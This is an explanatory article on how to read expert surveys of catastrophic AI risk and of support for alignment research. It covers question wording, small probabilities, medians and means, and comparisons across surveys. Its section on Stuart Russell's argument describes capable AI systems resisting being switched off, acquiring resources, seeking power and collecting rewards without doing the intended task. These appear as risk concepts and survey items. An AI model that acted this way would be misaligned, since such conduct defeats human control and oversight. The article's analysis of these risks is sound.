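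Surveying more people doesn't fix problems with question wording. Grace and colleagues note that the uncertainty band around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more.

### Four ways of asking about extinction

Some changes in wording don't affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents an extra example of AI safety research, about biases in AI models, before asking how much priority such research should have. Their answers were no different from the other half's.

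The extinction questions are harder to judge. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of the question, each about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also asks everyone how good or bad the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be.

| Version | Cause | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
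| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None |
| Within 100 years | "future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | "within the next 100 years" |
| Effect of HLMI | HLMI, which respondents must assume will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None |

In 2023 the median answer to each of the four questions was either 5% or 10%, and Grace and colleagues emphasise this consistency. It shows that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. For example, the word "disempowerment" can't explain all of it, because the HLMI question doesn't contain that word and its median was also 5%.

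The question about extinction from losing control of AI should have received a lower estimate than the general question about extinction from AI, which also covers other causes, such as people deliberately using AI to design a weapon. Instead, its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median overstates the difference between the two versions. In the general version, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, and in the loss-of-control version 51% did. Because so many people choose 5% or 10%, this four-point difference, which could be due to chance, was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, the figure for the narrower question was not clearly lower, as it should have been.

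The 100-year deadline didn't change the median. Respondents may think nearly all of the danger lies in this century. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Impacts Survey* found it far-fetched that much of the risk could be more than a century away. Alternatively, respondents may have skimmed over the last few words of the question.

The mean answer to the HLMI question was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the other three. Respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which reminds them of other possibilities. They also had to judge whether an outcome would be bad, as well as whether it would happen. The same reader suggested that some people may see severe disempowerment as a good thing. Someone who would be glad to hand the world over to wiser machines could, without contradiction, put 30% on disempowerment and 0% on "extremely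 bad".

News reports can easily blur these distinctions. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, and that question also covered futures in which humanity survives but is disempowered.

Critics quoted by Scientific American object that framing the questions around extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If they are right, the agreement between the versions does not answer their objection, because every version mentions extinction. Every version also asks for a percentage, which may matter more than the mention of extinction.

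### Why small probabilities are hard to ask about

Few people have much practice in telling a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and both feel "very unlikely". A researcher who considers extinction very unlikely and has to enter a percentage will probably type 1. On reflection she might think one in ten thousand is closer to the truth, but she would have to type 0.01, and people rarely think in hundredths of a percent. She could also type 0, but that would mean she considers extinction impossible.

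Mistakes about very small risks also tend to be overestimates, because nobody can answer less than zero. Suppose 100 people all believe the risk is one in ten thousand, but ten of them write 50% because they don't know how to put a number on it. The mean rises to about 5%, which is 500 times what they believe. The median stays at one in ten thousand, which is a good reason to prefer medians for such questions. However, the median would also be too high if most people rounded up to 1%.

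The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public to test how much the answer format matters. Changing the format lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction by orders of magnitude. A fall of just two orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 2,000. People's opinions of AI are unlikely to have differed that much because of the format, so at least one of the formats, and perhaps both, probably produced figures that didn't reflect what people thought.

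The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. A format that presents one in a million as an ordinary answer may lower people's estimates, just as a percentage box may raise them. AI researchers work with probabilities, so they could be less easily swayed than the public. But ESPAI's extinction questions don't vary the format in this way, so the agreement among their results can't show that researchers are unaffected by it.

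The exact figures are least reliable where they are smallest. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more is somewhat more reliable, because someone who enters 1% but means 0.01% is below 10% either way. That share can still mislead, since some respondents may answer 10% only to say that they can't rule out extinction.

### Rating a worry and naming one

ESPAI also asks about risks without using probabilities. Respondents rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% said AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 46% and 43% for the two scenarios closest to alignment, which involve powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

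When the University College London team asked respondents an open question about their biggest worry, only 3% named existential risk. People could quote the 3% to dismiss the subject or the 46% to promote it.

Both figures can be true, even of the same people. If 46 of 100 researchers think that badly set AI goals deserve substantial concern, all 46 might still worry more about deepfakes, which they can already see. In that case, none of the 100 would mention badly set goals when asked for their biggest worry. A rating measures how many people think a worry is serious once somebody has raised it, while an open question about the biggest worry counts only those who think of it without help and put it ahead of everything else.

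Likewise, a researcher can put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% and still name false information as her main worry because she considers it almost certain. Portfolio makes a similar point, that someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

Rating lists and open questions both have weaknesses. People rating a list don't have to choose between scenarios, so they can mark all eleven as extreme. In 2023, each scenario got one of the top two ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Lists also steer people's attention. AI Impacts let respondents add a scenario of their own that year, but only 115 of the 1,345 people who rated the list did so. When asked an open question, people tend to write what they have recently read or talked about. The organisers must then group the answers, and the result depends on choices such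 as whether to put "losing control" and "human extinction" in the same category.

A rating also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the two. Deepfakes may rank first because respondents think they are certain to cause some harm, while AI with the wrong goals may rank lower because respondents think it improbable, although it would be far worse. The difference matters to someone choosing a career, because working to prevent an unlikely catastrophe can still be worthwhile if the catastrophe would be enormous.

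*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's study, describes a way around this. The organisers asked 272 experts to spread their probability over different levels of harm for each risk, so a respondent could say that a risk would most likely do minor damage but had a small chance of ending in catastrophe. The experts did this for different scenarios, including one in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. That is closer to what the student needs, because it begins to separate the danger from what people do about it. But the estimates cover only five years, so an expert who expects the worst danger in fifteen years can't express that. The method also requires experts to give more small probabilities, with all the problems those have.

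### When respondents predict other people's opinions

Readers can also mistake the subject of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, LEAP, to predict what others would conclude about which scenario for future AI progress had come true. Readers reported the answers as the panel's probabilities for the scenarios themselves.

Suppose a question of this kind asks what share of a panel will later describe AI progress as rapid. One panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so she answers 25%. Another thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will, so he also answers 25%. They give the same answer despite having very different views, and only his answer happens to equal the probability he gives to rapid progress.

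Organisers have a good reason to ask such questions. They cannot measure "rapid progress" directly, but they can check the forecasts later by counting how many panellists choose that description. However, the result is easy to misquote. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the LEAP questions in an appendix of more than thirty pages, where few people who read a headline will look for them.

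### A checklist for reading survey questions

- Find the original question, because news reports often merge several versions or shorten them.
- Write down the outcome, its cause and the deadline. "Extinction", "extinction or disempowerment" and "catastrophe" are different outcomes.
- Look for anything that respondents had to assume, such as that HLMI will exist or that science will continue undisturbed.
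- Check whether they judged what will be possible, what people will actually adopt, or what other people will think.
- See what came just before the question, especially examples or a list of hard cases.
- Note the form of the answer. If it was a very small probability, find out whether the organisers also tried another format.
- If respondents rated a list, check whether they could give everything the top rating. If they named a worry themselves, check how many they could name.
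- For a date or a combined probability, find out how the organisers got from individual answers to one number.
- Compare two years only if the wording stayed the same.

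## Reading the estimates of catastrophic risk

The general question about catastrophe in ESPAI 2024 was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. For October 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.

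Researchers' concern probably grew between the two rounds, but not by much. Over the fourteen months, the median estimate doubled, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. The median exaggerates the change because so many respondents answer exactly 5% or exactly 10% that it can jump from one to the other when a few percent of them change their answer.

The median was also 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts asked only about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists that year's median for each of five outcomes: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because AI Impacts took the median for each outcome separately, and the person in the middle on one outcome is usually not in the middle on the others. The five medians together therefore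 don't describe a typical researcher's forecast.

None of ESPAI's figures is an estimate of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace explains that she added disempowerment to include futures in which some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. But nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Someone who answers 10% might mean a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that people live on without any say in what happens. Grace sees some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part, since several respondents commented on other outcomes. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" and "disempowerment" make people think of different causes.

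### How far apart the answers are

For 2024, AI Impacts also combined the answers to all three versions of its extinction question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. The mean was 18.2%.

Most of that mean comes from the highest quarter of answers. If the people below 10% gave 3% on average and those between 10% and 25% gave 13%, together they would contribute 4.7 percentage points to the mean. The other 13.5 points would have to come from the highest quarter, whose average answer would be 52%. The 3% and 13% are guesses, but 5% and 15% would still put the highest quarter's average at about 46%. So a sizeable minority of AI authors seem to think catastrophe is about as likely as not, while half think it unlikely.

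Careless rounding can't explain answers as high as 5%. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller numbers, but she doesn't see how someone who means a tiny fraction of 1% would write 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about machines smarter than humans gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. If the high answers came from haste, these respondents should have given lower ones. But people who are already worried probably also spend more time thinking about the subject.

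Many researchers who expect AI to turn out well still see a serious risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence for the 10% figure, because their training text probably includes reports of ESPAI's results.

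### Median, mean and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five researchers put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 10%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 18.2%. These are close to the median and mean in ESPAI 2024.

Forecasters sometimes use another summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. For *n* respondents with odds *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the combined odds are

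*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

and the combined probability is *G* / (1 + *G*). The five researchers' odds are about 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.176 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000156, and its fifth root is 0.109. Dividing 0.109 by 1.109 gives a combined probability of 9.9%.

The table shows what happens to each summary when one of the five researchers changes their answer.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
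|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% | 10% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| 1%, 5%, **5%**, 15%, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, **99%** | 10% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| **0.01%**, 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% | 10% | 18.0% | 4.2% |

The median best describes what a typical respondent thinks, because a few extreme answers can't move it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, and it can jump when one person changes their answer from 5% to 10%.

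The mean is more useful for some decisions. If the student deciding about alignment work believed that one of these five researchers was right, but had no idea which, she should put the risk at the mean, 18.2%, because it gives each answer a one-in-five chance of being correct. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe could use the mean for the same reason. However, one person who types 99% without much thought can raise the mean by several points.

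The geometric mean of odds makes sense when each person has evidence of their own. A researcher might have good reasons for estimating 0.01% rather than 1%. That difference hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds by more than half. The method is a poor fit for ESPAI because it is highly sensitive to very small probabilities, which people have trouble telling apart. A single answer of 0% would also make the combined result 0%, so anyone using the method would have to remove or change such answers first.

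For most purposes, the best summary is the median together with the shares of respondents whose estimates exceed 10% and 25%. A median of 10% and a mean of 18% differ by less than a factor of two, and changing the answer format can move estimates by far more than that.

### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction comes from ESPAI 2022. In that survey, AI Impacts asked three questions about outcomes of this kind, and the median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%. The 10% median was for the question about humans failing to control future AI systems, and it means that at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more. The survey had 738 respondents, but AI Impacts showed this version of the question to only some of them.

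People who repeated the result left out disempowerment, turned "at least 10%" into "10%", and attributed the estimate to AI researchers rather than to the people who had answered one question. They also ignored the other two medians. The median on the general question was 5%, so they could just as accurately have said that half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or less.

The 2023 results fitted the claim only a little better. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on the question, and the share was below half on the general question. AI Impacts itself summarised this as "a third to a half". Some journalists were careful. TIME, for example, correctly reported that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

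ESPAI 2024 supports more of the claim. The median answer to the general question, which specifies no cause, is now 10%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. But "half of AI researchers" is still inaccurate, because the figure covers only people who responded. The question also still includes disempowerment. Portfolio's teaser for its article keeps "at least 10%" and mentions loss of power, but it too attributes the view to half of AI researchers.

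About half of the published AI researchers who responded to a survey in late 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

### Comparing different groups

Other groups have also estimated the risk of catastrophe, but they often answered different questions. The last column of the table shows which figures are comparable. "None" means that no other row covers a similar outcome over a similar period.

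| Group and date | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | ESPAI, December 2024 |
| ESPAI authors, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | ESPAI, October 2023 |
| ESPAI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5% | AI safety leaders, roughly |
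| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | ESPAI's 100-year question, roughly |
| XPT experts, June–October 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Median 6% | XPT superforecasters |
| XPT superforecasters, June–October 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Median 1% | XPT experts |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Median 2% | LEAP, rapid progress |
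| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years because of AI | 2100 | Median 10% | LEAP, slow progress |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% | None |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from one type of AI risk | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk | None |

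The AI safety leaders were 59 people who answered a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, so the lowest matched the median among AI authors in 2023. High estimates are expected from this group, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely spend their careers trying to reduce it. The question also didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have included nuclear war or engineered diseases. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad future. The 25% therefore shows how people already in the field see the danger, but it isn't an independent check on the estimates of AI authors in general.

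The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a cleaner comparison because experts on various threats to humanity answered the same questions over the same months as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe from any cause, defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

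Those figures cover every cause, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites an XPT estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century. This must be the experts' estimate, because a reader commenting on the institute's announcement gives 0.38% for the superforecasters. Both groups answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither figure shows what they would say today. The figures also can't be compared directly with the 5% from the 2023 ESPAI, which includes disempowerment and has no deadline.

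The share of respondents who expect an outcome is also different from the probability they give it. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, Playtech reports. If everyone in the poll had put the chance of such an effect at 40%, most would probably have chosen a milder answer, and the share could have been zero. In the same poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Very plausible" could mean 20% to one person and 80% to another, so this result can't go into the table either.

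### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Panellists gave separate answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

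| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is true for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, although a median as small as 0.08% is hard to take literally.

Each column gives the risk by 2100 under one scenario, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted these estimates and thought there was a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress would put the overall risk at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Someone who accepted the same estimates but was sure that progress would be rapid would put it at 10%.

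Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with rapid progress could also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries, and panellists may have taken that into account. The institute claims only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective measures first.

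LEAP also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. For someone choosing between alignment and, say, preventing pandemics, AI's share may be more useful than the risk from AI on its own.

LEAP's 10% for rapid progress matches ESPAI's 2024 median, but the two questions cover different events. If AI helped terrorists create a virus that killed a billion people, and the world then recovered, that would count as a catastrophe under LEAP's question but not under ESPAI's. If AI systems permanently took power without killing anyone, that would count only under ESPAI's. To count under both, a catastrophe would have to kill a large part of humanity quickly and end human control for good, as sudden extinction would.

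A journalist could use "AI catastrophe" for events of very different severity, and the probability estimates depend heavily on how severe the event is. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, the medians were 1% and 5%.

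### What the Delphi study counted as catastrophic

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's 2025 study was a Delphi study, which means the experts answered anonymously in several rounds. After each round they could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. This helps remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition.

Over three rounds, the 272 experts judged how much harm each of 24 types of AI risk would do by late 2030, on a five-level scale that ended in "catastrophic". If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, and 16.6% for reckless competition between AI developers or states. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with what the organisers called pragmatic mitigations, it stayed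 above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These figures cover much more than extinction, for which they would be astonishing. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A series of cyberattacks that cost banks $101 billion would count even if nobody died.

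A loss of $100 billion is much less extreme than the death of a million people. Treating the two as equal values a life at $100,000. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so five years at that level would total about $100 billion. Not all of that crime involves AI, but an expert who adds up losses over the whole period could reach the threshold without imagining anything like the end of humanity.

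This threshold also helps explain the list of risks that stayed above 10% despite mitigations. The list includes environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, alongside dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power. Job losses could easily cost $100 billion by 2030, though few people expect them to kill everyone by then.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges most of these problems. It notes that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. It treats the 10% mark only as a convenient reference level, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

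LEAP provides a rough check on these figures. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for a single type of risk by late 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the difference may come from intangible harms, which LEAP's question doesn't mention. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while LEAP's are medians. Still, the comparison suggests the Delphi estimates are on the high side.

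Adding up the 24 probabilities would also be wrong. Eighteen of them are 10% or more, so the sum would be at least 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

NDTV's coverage shows how easily readers can mistake the Delphi study's results for estimates of extinction. It first quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, and then presents the Delphi study as less alarming because its 272 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. NDTV states the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, but it reduces 18 separate results to one. Because both figures are 10%, readers who remember only the numbers will think Hinton and the experts agree.

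## What researchers say about the importance of alignment and safety research

Estimates of AI risk don't measure how much researchers value alignment work, because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may still believe that research can't reduce it, or that there is no hurry to start. AI Impacts asks about the value of this work separately. It shows some ESPAI respondents a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, first published in 2014, about machines that pursue badly specified goals. It then asks them whether the argument points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is.

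In 2023, most of the AI researchers surveyed called the alignment problem very important and harder than other problems in AI. But they were evenly split on whether working on it was more valuable than working on something else.

### Russell's argument and the answers to it

Russell worries about machines that make very good decisions, rather than machines that become conscious. By "good" he means that the decisions score highly on a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. He sees two problems. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to define. And any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

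He also gives a mathematical reason why a small omission from a system's objective can do great harm. If the objective depends on only some of the things the system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

For example, suppose a program divides a factory's budget of 100 between production, *x*, and pollution control, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. The owners tell it to maximise *x*. The best solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, because every unit spent on pollution control is a unit less for production. But suppose the owners wanted both, and the outcome is worth *x* × *y* to them. They would have preferred to spend 50 on each, which is worth 2,500, while the program's solution is worth nothing. A less capable program might have stopped at *x* = 80 and done less damage. Russell compares this to the story of King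 Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

About 1,300 people answered each of the three questions in 2023.

| | Is it an important problem? | How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer | Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much harder: 21% | Much more valuable: 9% |
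| Second | Very important: 41% | Harder: 36% | More valuable: 22% |
| Middle | Moderately important: 32% | As hard: 30% | As valuable: 39% |
| Fourth | Not important: 9% | Easier: 10% | Less valuable: 22% |
| Lowest | Not a real problem: 5% | Much easier: 3% | Much less valuable: 8% |

Of the respondents, 54% considered the problem at least very important, and 57% considered it harder than other problems. 31% said working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems and 30% said it was less valuable, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

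Grace and colleagues report the same pattern for 2022. They also found that respondents had come to see the problem as more important, urgent and difficult since 2016.

These answers probably overstate how much researchers agree with Russell. Respondents had just read the case for taking the problem seriously and none of the case against it, and three of the five answers to the first question began with "yes". Many will also have recognised Russell's name.

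It is also unclear which part of the argument they accepted. Anyone who has trained a system with rewards knows that it can collect the reward without doing the job. A researcher can call that a very important problem without believing that capable machines will try to protect themselves and gather resources. Other answers from 2023 suggest that many researchers doubt that machines will behave this way. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 people how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not. That doesn't contradict Russell outright, since he was writing about any sufficiently capable system and respondents may not expect such systems by 2043. But it means the 54% can't all be counted as people who fear an AI takeover.

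In the same survey, 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research almost entirely or to a large extent, compared with 59% in 2022. This can be consistent with the 54%, because a researcher may think that the public fears robots that become conscious and hate their makers, consider that fear nonsense, and still think that badly specified goals are a serious problem. Russell's text encourages this combination of views, because he dismisses the first fear before raising the second.

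Respondents in 2023 were also judging a nine-year-old argument. Russell describes a machine with an explicit objective, which doesn't fit a chatbot very well, so some respondents may have rated the problem lower. They might rate it differently now, after events such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was close to what Russell warned of.

### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

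Grace and colleagues point out that respondents didn't generally see work on the alignment problem as more valuable than work on other problems, but they don't explain why. The answer scales are part of the reason. A researcher could call twenty different problems "very important". Only the top answer to the importance question, "among the most important problems in the field", compares alignment with other problems, and just 13% chose it. Given that, the 31% who rated work on alignment as more valuable than work on other problems is a surprisingly high share.

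In the survey, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or more, and 69% did not rate work on it as more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, as the nearly identical response totals suggest, at least 23% must have done both, because the two percentages add up to 123%. The share of respondents who held this combination, which is the one that needs explaining, may therefore be as low as 23% or as high as 54%.

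Respondents may also have interpreted "valuable" in different ways. Some may have compared what one more researcher would achieve on each problem, so that "as valuable" meant there was nothing to gain by moving people from a typical topic to alignment. Others may have compared all the work on alignment with all the work on another problem. Their answer would then mean that alignment deserves about as many researchers as a typical AI problem, which could be far more than it has. The doctoral student deciding whether to change topic needs the first comparison, but she can't tell how many respondents made it.

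Other people think the problem is very important and hard but see no special value in working on it now. They could have several reasons.

**It is too early.** The survey results fit poorly with this being the main reason to wait. In 2023, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047. Someone could reasonably want to wait because the systems of the 2040s may work so differently that today's research won't apply to them. But if this were the main reason, respondents should have put more value on working on the problem as HLMI came closer. They began to see the problem as more urgent between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved by thirteen years, yet the overall pattern of answers stayed the same. The next round of ESPAI will be a better test, since respondents who have read about the summer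 of 2026 will find it harder to think of the problem as distant.

**It is too hard.** Suppose solving alignment would be worth three times as much as solving a typical AI problem, but a year of work makes only a third as much progress towards a solution. A year of work would then be equally valuable on either problem. A respondent who thinks this way would call alignment important, hard and about as valuable to work on as other AI problems, which matches the pattern in the table. But difficulty can also be a reason to start sooner, because a hard problem takes longer to solve and nobody knows how much time is left.

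**Ordinary research will take care of it.** A company whose chatbot ignores instructions loses customers, so it will try to fix the fault whether or not anybody calls that alignment research. On this view, specialists would mostly do what engineers would have done anyway. People who believe this should be less likely to call the problem harder than other problems, so this view probably explains only a minority of the answers. Researchers could easily check by asking respondents how likely the problem is to be solved in time if nobody works on it specifically.

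**People value their own field.** Almost everyone who receives the questionnaire works on some other problem in AI, presumably because they think it is worth their time. When they compare alignment with "other problems", they are likely to think of their own, which would lower the ratings for any problem that few respondents work on. To measure the effect, AI Impacts could ask people to rate several problems, including one from their own field and a couple of unfashionable ones. If they rated every unfamiliar problem as merely average, the alignment rating would tell us little about how important alignment is.

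Some of these reasons can be tested without a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023. If respondents who expect HLMI late rate work on the problem today as less valuable, that would support the first reason. If those who called the problem "much harder" gave lower ratings than those who called it "as hard", that would support the second. To test the fourth, one could compare respondents by research area, since Grace and colleagues asked which area they had worked in longest. Researchers who train systems with rewards, for example, meet badly specified goals more often than people who work on image recognition. But if they rate alignment higher, it might be out of loyalty to a neighbouring topic or because they know more about it, and the data can't separate these two explanations.

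Surveys could ask respondents who call a problem very important, but no more valuable to work on than other problems, why they gave those ratings. Their answers would be more informative than any of these comparisons.

### How many researchers want more safety research

AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2023, 34% said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less". Grace and colleagues, and Portfolio for 2024, report that the share who wanted more has grown since 2016.

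| Round | Respondents to this question | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | – | 72% |

Nearly all of the growth took place between 2016 and 2022. With 263 respondents, the 2022 figure has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, so the increases from 68% to 70% and then to 72% may not reflect real growth. ESPAI 2022 closed in early August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most researchers therefore already wanted more safety research before chatbots and open letters brought AI risk into the newspapers.

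It is tempting to read the 72% as support for alignment research, but the questionnaire's definition covers a great deal more. Safety research is any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. In 2023, the questionnaire gave these examples:

- making machine-learning systems easier for people to interpret, so that they are safer and more robust
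- studying long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
- finding and reducing biases in AI models (shown to only half of the respondents)
- policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI

Only the second example is mainly about the kind of catastrophe described in Russell's argument. Interpretability can help with alignment, because researchers who can see how a system reaches its decisions are more likely to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. But a bank that has to explain why its software turned down a loan needs interpretability too. The policy example isn't about reducing risk, so it doesn't fit well with the definition above.

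A respondent could therefore ask for much more safety research solely because she wants AI systems that people can understand, and she would have good reason to. When Grace and colleagues asked 912 people whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely.

The definition also excludes any reduction in risk that comes simply from systems becoming more capable. If a better language model makes fewer dangerous mistakes in medical advice, the work that improved it doesn't count as safety research. Researchers disagree about how much safety comes from capability in this way, so two people could apply the same definition and count quite different projects.

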